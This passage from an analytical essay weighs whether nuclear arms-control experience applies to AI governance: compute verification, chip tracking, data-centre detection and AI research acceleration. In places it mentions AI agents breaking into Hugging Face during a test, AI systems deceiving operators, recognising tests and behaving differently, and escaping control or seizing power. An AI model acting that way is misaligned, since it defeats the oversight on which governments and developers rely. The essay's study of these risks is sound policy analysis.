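They could ignore an alarm unless many chips raised it together, since large training runs use thousands of chips at once. A test on one chip cannot show how well this would work, and Kimpson also used a very small model. Kimpson found a more serious weakness as well. If somebody corrupts the recording of permitted work, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign of a problem. The IAEA has a similar problem with an instrument that always reads slightly low.

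Both experiments used the same type of chip, hosted by the same company, Amodo Design. This evidence is limited, but it is a respectable start, since seismologists at Geneva in 1958 had data from only one underground nuclear explosion.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world. It would convert all data going in or out into hashes, short fingerprints that change if anybody alters the data. The inspector would receive only the hashes and could later pick some at random. The company would then have to produce the original data in a protected facility, where a check would show whether it matched the company's declared work. If a company misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record (1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96).

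The device would make it hard for a company to get the results of a secret computation out of the building, though it would not stop the company from running one. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters would let the company confirm that every signal sent to the inspector contained only hashes. A government could test whether the idea works by building a demonstration model, which Cankaya and colleagues expect to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

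### How small a data centre could inspectors find?

None of these devices helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about, and the IAEA had the same problem in Iraq. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification will fail here first. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of that size. One program that searches satellite photographs for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

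Whether small sites matter depends on how much computing a treaty allows. Four of the eight proposals set a figure above which they would ban training, and these figures run from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate that does not come from the proposals. Then

days needed = operations / (chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400).

A developer with 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. With 100 chips, which fit in a shipping container, a developer would reach 10^24 operations in about 290 days, enough to break the treaty under the strictest proposal. The same 100 chips would need nearly 800 years to break it under the loosest.

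The computing needed for a dangerous AI system falls as developers find more efficient methods, while the plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. An AI treaty would therefore have to keep lowering its computing limit, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

Controlling the supply of chips is more promising. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, another company makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make the special memory they need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search only for chips made before the treaty began. The consultants of 1946 wanted to control uranium at the mine for much the same reason.

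However, there are already a lot of chips to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but the large sites in its catalogue hold only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further work. They leave out legal and political obstacles and how governments would respond to a violation, which proved very important in the case of North Korea.

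### Would an IAEA for AI work?

OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. They wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. The comparison still has supporters, including a candidate for UN secretary-general (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

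The United Nations already has an international scientific panel on AI. In September 2026, after AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the platform Hugging Face, the panel issued its first thematic brief, calling for stronger safeguards (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). The panel can assess evidence and warn governments, but it has no inspectors.

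Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is among those sceptical of a similar agency for AI. He told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti in July 2026 that algorithms were too complex for anybody to cover developments in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to govern them all. He would rather work with the leading companies to obtain some minimum guarantees. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October that an AI agency was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

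Grossi's objection is strong against an agency that tried to judge what every AI system might do, but weaker against one that counted chips and checked how much training they had done, because its inspectors would not need to understand the algorithms. But governments care about computing mainly because of the systems it produces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Nobody has a comparable way to show that an AI system will not do something disastrous.

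The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward precedent for AI governance because it has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Like research in biology, AI research is widespread, involves many private companies and has both peaceful and military uses, and software is even harder to inspect than a laboratory.

Another difficulty is who would accept inspection. The NPT requires safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and the other recognised nuclear powers voluntarily let the IAEA into some civilian plants, but it never inspected their weapons programmes. The most advanced AI developers are in the United States and China, so an agency that copied this arrangement might inspect other countries but not the two that matter most. Those two would probably need something closer to START, under which each side inspected the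 other.

Researchers from the United States and China have started to discuss what verification of frontier AI might involve. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, consider checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and recommend research that both countries could trust. Their work resembles the proposal for sealed seismic stations that American and Soviet scientists made at Pugwash in 1962, but it presents options for discussion rather than a single plan.

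### Can the nuclear profession help?

In 2026, several groups called for AI developers and arms control specialists to work together. Shaw and colleagues want a permanent forum where AI companies, governments and weapons experts can meet before a crisis, because each knows only part of the problem. The organisers of an April conference in California published seven principles, including human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and a duty on AI developers to help anticipate risks. Several leading AI companies have agreed that the process needs to continue, and a second conference is expected in April 2027. By contrast, negotiators at the 2026 NPT review conference removed every mention of AI from their draft.

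Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, go further and argue that arms control in its present form is not ready for advanced AI in military use. Two countries might sign an agreement and then let AI systems advise their commanders. If those systems could deceive their operators, neither government could promise how its own system would behave. Because diplomats cannot solve this alone, Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role and to learn how arms controllers think about stability and verification. They also suggest monitoring only the computing used for military AI, which would intrude less on civilian work. But inspectors would have to tell military computing from civilian computing, and both often use the same kinds of chip.

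AI workers have organised as well. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Most signatories presumably still build AI for a living. Similarly, few members of the Federation of American Scientists worked full-time on nuclear control in 1946.

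Some nuclear expertise has already reached AI governance. In 2025, five researchers described the six ways of verifying AI agreements. Three of them were then at RAND, where Wohlstetter had studied bomber bases. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, spoke at the California conference.

However, the nuclear field has little capacity to spare. If an AI agency hired 35 of the IAEA's inspectors, the IAEA would lose about a tenth of them while Iran's uranium remains unverified. The test-ban network is also short of money. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private supporters of nuclear policy research, decided in 2021 to wind down its nuclear grants. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimates that roughly $30 million a year in private funding remains in the field.

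AI companies can probably pay more than most employers in nuclear policy. They have begun to hire people to study the security risks of their models, but Shaw and colleagues say that qualified candidates are few and competition for them is intense. If companies recruit from nuclear policy and nobody trains replacements, AI governance would gain experts by taking them from a field that governments may soon need again.

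Borrowing nuclear experts to teach would do less damage than borrowing them to inspect. A former New START inspector could spend a few weeks showing AI researchers how two hostile governments agreed on what to measure, who could enter a building and what to do when a host refused. That experience becomes scarcer each year without inspections.

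## Does the nuclear experience carry over to a world with transformative AI?

The case for late preparation assumes that after transformative AI arrives, as after 1945, experts will need time to learn their subject and governments will need human experts. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord works out the value of a slow project, using the example of a book. A book takes about five years to have a real effect because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for readers. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so if a book that comes too late is worthless, the project keeps 80 per cent of the expected value it would have had with no deadline.

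### How much is late work worth?

Ord's figure is cautious, since late work might be worth something. A more general version is

value kept = (1 − p) + p × v,

where p is the chance that the work matures after transformative AI arrives, and v is the share of its value that survives if it does. Ord's book has p = 0.2 and v = 0. Someone who expects transformative AI sooner might set p at 0.7. The last column of the table shows how much better a slow project would have to be than a quick one that is certain to finish in time.

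| Chance of being late (p) | Share of value that survives (v) | Value kept | How much better it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.25 times |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.2 times |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | 3.3 times |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 2 times |

People's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord therefore guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time. He also points out that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later. This makes direct work today more valuable, which can outweigh the risk that a slow project comes too late.

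In the nuclear case, v was above zero, because governments acted on advice that came between nine and 52 years after the first bombs. But nobody can say whether it was 0.1 or 0.9, because we don't know what the same advice would have achieved earlier. v also varied between pieces of work. Research on detecting underground tests lost little by starting after 1945, since there were no underground tests to study until 1957. The proposal to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test lost nearly all its value once the test took place.

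Raising v from 0 to 0.3 adds only 6 percentage points to the value kept when p is 0.2, but 21 points when p is 0.7. The precedent therefore matters most to people who expect transformative AI soon. But many of them expect it soon because they think AI will automate AI research, and in that case change would probably also be very fast afterwards. This gives them reason to choose a lower v than people who expect a slow transition. With p at 0.7 and v at only 0.1, a project keeps 37 per cent of its value.

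### Would experts have time to learn?

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb seven years after its first fission bomb. Even at that pace, some advice quickly went out of date, as when missiles made RAND's plans for evacuating bombers useless. AI may change much faster than nuclear weapons did.

The best evidence of this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

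A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. AI improves partly because companies train it with more computing power each year. If that growth stays the same, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra then uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments are equally important:

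pace of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments).

To double or triple the pace with the same computing power, researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first and need more and more help to sustain the new pace. It is as if everybody at Anthropic had ten days for every one that a diplomat or doctoral student outside has.

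Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He thinks automated research could then fit as much progress into one year as there was between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. At that rate, AI would advance as much during a four-year doctorate as it would have in 24 years at the old pace. A student who started a doctorate in August 1945 and took 24 years would still have been studying when the test ban and the NPT were signed.

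There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen so soon. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Cotra's own model also shows how much other inputs hold research back, since a tenfold increase in labour only doubles progress. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better ones.)

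Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is too little evidence that better AI could keep speeding up AI research for long with a fixed supply of chips. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion in capabilities before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. On that timeline, a student who began a doctorate in 2027 would probably finish years before full automation and would hardly need the nuclear precedent. The precedent would be most useful if transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and then developed over a decade or more, which is possible but which neither Patel nor Erdil forecasts.

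Some expertise should also last through rapid change. Someone who can trace chips from a factory, or write inspection rules that a suspicious government will accept, does not have to start again with every new model. Knowledge of how a particular model misbehaves will probably go out of date much sooner.

Governments could also give experts more time to prepare. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence until society decides there is a compelling case to end it. Nuclear experts had time mostly because bombs and missiles were slow to build, but AI experts may need an agreement to get it. Two rivals are unlikely to agree to stop unless each can check on the other, so at least a few verification experts would have to be ready before an agreement could give the others more time.

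### Would governments still need human experts?

No machine could have done Wohlstetter's or Brodie's job in the 1950s. But if Patel is right about 2030, a verification expert who finishes training in 2031 will be worse at the work than a computer program.

How soon that happens may depend on how easy the work is to check. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that current AI is still worse than people at almost everything. It can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, but it can't edit Patel's videos. It does best where a computer can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

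Some governance work can be checked quickly. AI could search a monitoring device for security flaws, or learn to tell permitted from prohibited computing by a chip's power use. But negotiators may need years to find out whether they correctly judged what the Chinese or American government would accept. AI would therefore probably take over the seismologist's calculations well before the negotiator's judgement. In the 1963 test ban talks, the number of inspections was a political question that better calculations could not have settled.

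Ord adds that even a superintelligent system might lack experience. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that such a system could be like an exceptionally bright graduate who is the best candidate for any entry-level job but not yet ready to run a large company. Depending on the job, the system might need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level. Many copies could pool what they learned, but none could learn from events that had not happened yet.

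This is only a partial defence of human experts, because they lack the same experience. Nobody has ever inspected a data centre under an AI treaty, so a human graduate and an AI system would both start without experience, and the AI system might learn faster. The defence is stronger for people with long experience of related work, such as former New START inspectors.

Governments may still need human experts they trust after AI models match those experts' skill. An American model might write an excellent treaty, but Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that the text favoured the United States or contained a hidden loophole, and Americans would have the same worry about a treaty written by a Chinese model. Each government would want its own people to understand the text. When the United States and the Soviet Union argued about the size of underground nuclear tests in the 1980s, visits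 to each other's test sites helped because each side's scientists took the measurements themselves.

Officials would also need to know when the AI was wrong. Ord expects today's models to make at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation, as well as others that only a specialist would notice. He also complains that they tend to give answers the user will find convincing. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find, so people could need more training to check what AI produces, even as AI does more of the work.

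Superhuman AI might also fail to produce progress. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) describes a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. Litt presents this as a future to avoid, not a prediction. The story begins with an explosion in the number of mathematical results. A foreign ministry with 10,000 competent treaty drafts could have a similar problem if nobody there knew which one to propose.

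AI could also help experts finish sooner. Suppose a verification project would normally take ten years, and AI makes four-fifths of the work ten times as fast. The rest consists of meetings, building equipment and testing it in real data centres, and takes as long as before. The project then takes

10 × (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 2.8 years.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the slowest part limits the time AI can save. If AI did the faster part instantly, the project would still take two years. Much of the delay in the nuclear case came from this slower kind of work. American engineers spent years planning a cavity to hide a small nuclear test and never dug it, and the committee that wrote the IAEA's Additional Protocol needed 55 meetings.

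People who finish sooner may also learn less. Ord points out that a researcher who gives AI a four-hour task misses the understanding that would have come from doing it. Ord also thinks that many scientific breakthroughs depend on what the brain does during sleep and breaks, which software cannot speed up. This matters if good ideas about verification come only after long thought, as Ord argues using the example of crews cutting up bombers. For AI, Ord suggests that the United States and China could each destroy the same number of chips. But cutting up bombers also had to wait until governments were willing to destroy weapons they had paid for, and AI might not make governments willing any sooner.

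### Could the outcome be fixed before the experts are ready?

Experts had time to improve nuclear policy after 1945 partly because the first bombs did not settle how the nuclear age would end. The first transformative AI systems might settle much more. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, thinks that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). If AI systems or a small group of people took control permanently, anybody still writing a thesis on how to prevent it would be too late to help.

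The Manhattan Project faced one danger of this kind. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. The physicists calculated that this could not happen. They had to get it right before the first test, so an institute founded in 1946 would have come too late. In his 2022 study of the bomb's development, Ord credits them with taking the danger seriously but criticises the conditions in which they checked it, because wartime secrecy ruled out an outside review and the scientists badly wanted the weapon to work.

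The later record of the Los Alamos scientists is a reason for concern. In 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb that contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. They had spent longer calculating its power than calculating whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

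Ord also concludes from Soviet spying that AI safety research has to happen alongside the research that makes AI more capable. Some people have suggested that developers should instead make their systems more powerful first, then work out how to control them shortly before they reach general intelligence. That plan requires a large enough lead over rivals for developers to stop and do the safety work. But the most important ideas leaked from the American and British bomb projects within roughly two months to two years, despite extraordinary security. An AI company with similar leaks would have almost no time to do the safety work before rivals caught up.

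This does not contradict the case for training people who may be ready late. A doctoral student who starts now may finish after transformative AI arrives and still be useful. But a company that deliberately postpones its safety work assumes the delay will do no harm, and the nuclear case does not support that assumption.

An early lead in AI may not settle relations between countries as quickly as some people fear. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a rival that had taken care to protect its nuclear weapons. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its computers from outside networks, and the attacker could never test the whole plan in advance. If Fearon is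 right, a country with much better AI would still have to bargain with other nuclear powers, and it would need people who knew how to do it.

In the same collection, however, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might still attack first. Fearon's argument also doesn't cover AI that escapes human control or rule out other disasters. Fearon's main worry is that AI could help small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

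### Bombs do not act or design better bombs

After August 1945, the danger grew only as fast as people built more weapons. Each new bomber or missile needed a budget, a factory and somebody's decision, and each decision gave experts another chance to argue. An AI system can act without a new decision from its owner, and it can help design its replacement. Once AI does most of the research, developing each new generation may require far fewer human decisions.

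Deterrence may not work on AI systems. It relies on leaders who fear for their cities and their own lives, and nobody can assume that an AI system fears anything comparable. Inspection is more promising. IAEA inspectors already assume that the people showing them around may be lying, so they rely on seals and chemical traces that are hard to fake. Engineers could similarly design checks on an AI system that don't rely on what it reports about itself. But an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently, a problem nuclear inspectors have no experience with because plutonium stays the same while they study it.

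AI may give rivals more reason to cooperate than nuclear weapons did. An American bomb threatened the Soviet Union much more than it threatened the United States, but an AI system that escaped human control could threaten both China and the United States, whichever of them had built it. Both governments would have to believe in the danger. Ord thinks they may come to believe in it if progress is gradual and increasingly capable systems make the danger visible.

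Countries may also have no natural level at which to stop building up AI. Much of arms control theory depended on Brodie's idea that extra bombs stop helping beyond a certain point. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists the lack of such a point as one way AI differs from nuclear weapons. If so, a country that is slightly behind cannot assume it already has enough, and a limit that seems fair to both sides will be harder to find.

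### Companies own AI, and anyone can copy it

Governments owned the nuclear weapons that experts tried to control. Klyman and Piliero counted 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Experts in the 1950s could often change policy by persuading one air force or one president, while AI experts may also have to persuade several competing companies.

Ownership also affects whether a late remedy can reach existing systems. In 1962 Kennedy could order locks for warheads that were already in Europe, because the government knew where each one was. A company that runs a model on its own computers is in an even better position, since it can change or withdraw the model almost immediately. But once a company has released a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. The value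 of late expertise will therefore depend partly on whether the most dangerous systems stay on their owners' computers.

Civilian and military AI are also hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors could check its military uses only by looking deep into a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading governments and companies form a cartel whose members would make military systems recognisable, for example with special hardware or hidden digital marks. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems. The IAEA never had to win over its members' industries in quite this way, although West German and Japanese companies did much to shape its rules.

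AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) uses such differences to argue against copying the nuclear system at all. AI has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium, and smugglers have brought even the most advanced chips into China. The essay recommends building on standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and warns that work on an IAEA for AI would take time away from more practical efforts.

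This is a reasonable warning to anyone choosing what to study. If inspecting chips turns out to be useless, experts in it will have wasted their training whether they finish early or late. The warning is less persuasive as a criticism of nuclear experience in general, because arms control has always involved more than guarding ingredients. Klyman and Piliero point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but accepted rules for operating near each other and gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres. They suggest that governments could similarly warn each other before starting large training runs.

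AI Frontiers also argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually. That makes the nuclear case a poor guide to the arrival of transformative AI. If there is no single moment when everything changes, an expert who is too late for one generation of systems may still be in time for the next.

### Which transitions would resemble the nuclear age?

How far the precedent applies depends on how quickly AI changes and who controls it.

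| Kind of transition | Relevance of the nuclear case |
|---|---|
| Gradual: major steps take years, and people control the systems | Strong |
| Fast until governments agree to slow it | Strong for those who run the agreement, weak for those who must make it possible |
| Abrupt: AI overtakes experts in most fields within a year or two, but people stay in charge | Weak |
| AI systems or a small group take permanent control soon after arrival | Irrelevant |

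In a gradual transition, experts could study real systems and accidents, find out which controls worked, and persuade governments to extend them, much as they did after 1945. But a gradual transition could also mean a long period in which rivals cannot tell how capable each other's AI is. Sarah Kreps argues that such a period would be more dangerous than the arrival of advanced AI, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that racing encourages companies to cut corners on safety. The missile gap supports Kreps's concern about uncertainty, since the United States prepared for hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. But photographs corrected that mistake, so giving governments more information about each other's AI is probably a better remedy than a faster race.

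If governments agreed to slow AI development, they would need inspectors, lawyers and engineers for as long as the agreement lasted, and people who finished their training after it began could be as valuable as those who were there at the start. After an abrupt transition, the most useful people would probably be those whom officials already trusted. But the nuclear case offers only limited support for the idea that even they would have much influence, since Bush and Conant had senior positions and sound ideas in 1944 and still had little effect on what happened.

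Nobody knows which transition to expect, so a realistic v is an average over several. Suppose somebody thinks that, if transformative AI arrives before a project is finished, there is a 40 per cent chance of a gradual transition in which the work keeps 60 per cent of its value. There is also a 40 per cent chance of an abrupt one in which it keeps 15 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of a permanent loss of control in which it keeps nothing. Then

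v = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.3,

the value used in the first table. A more pessimistic person might put the same three chances at 10, 50 and 40 per cent. That lowers v to about 0.14, and a project with a 70 per cent chance of being late then keeps 39 per cent of its value instead of 51. The nuclear case can help to justify the 60 per cent for a gradual transition, but it says almost nothing about how likely that transition is.
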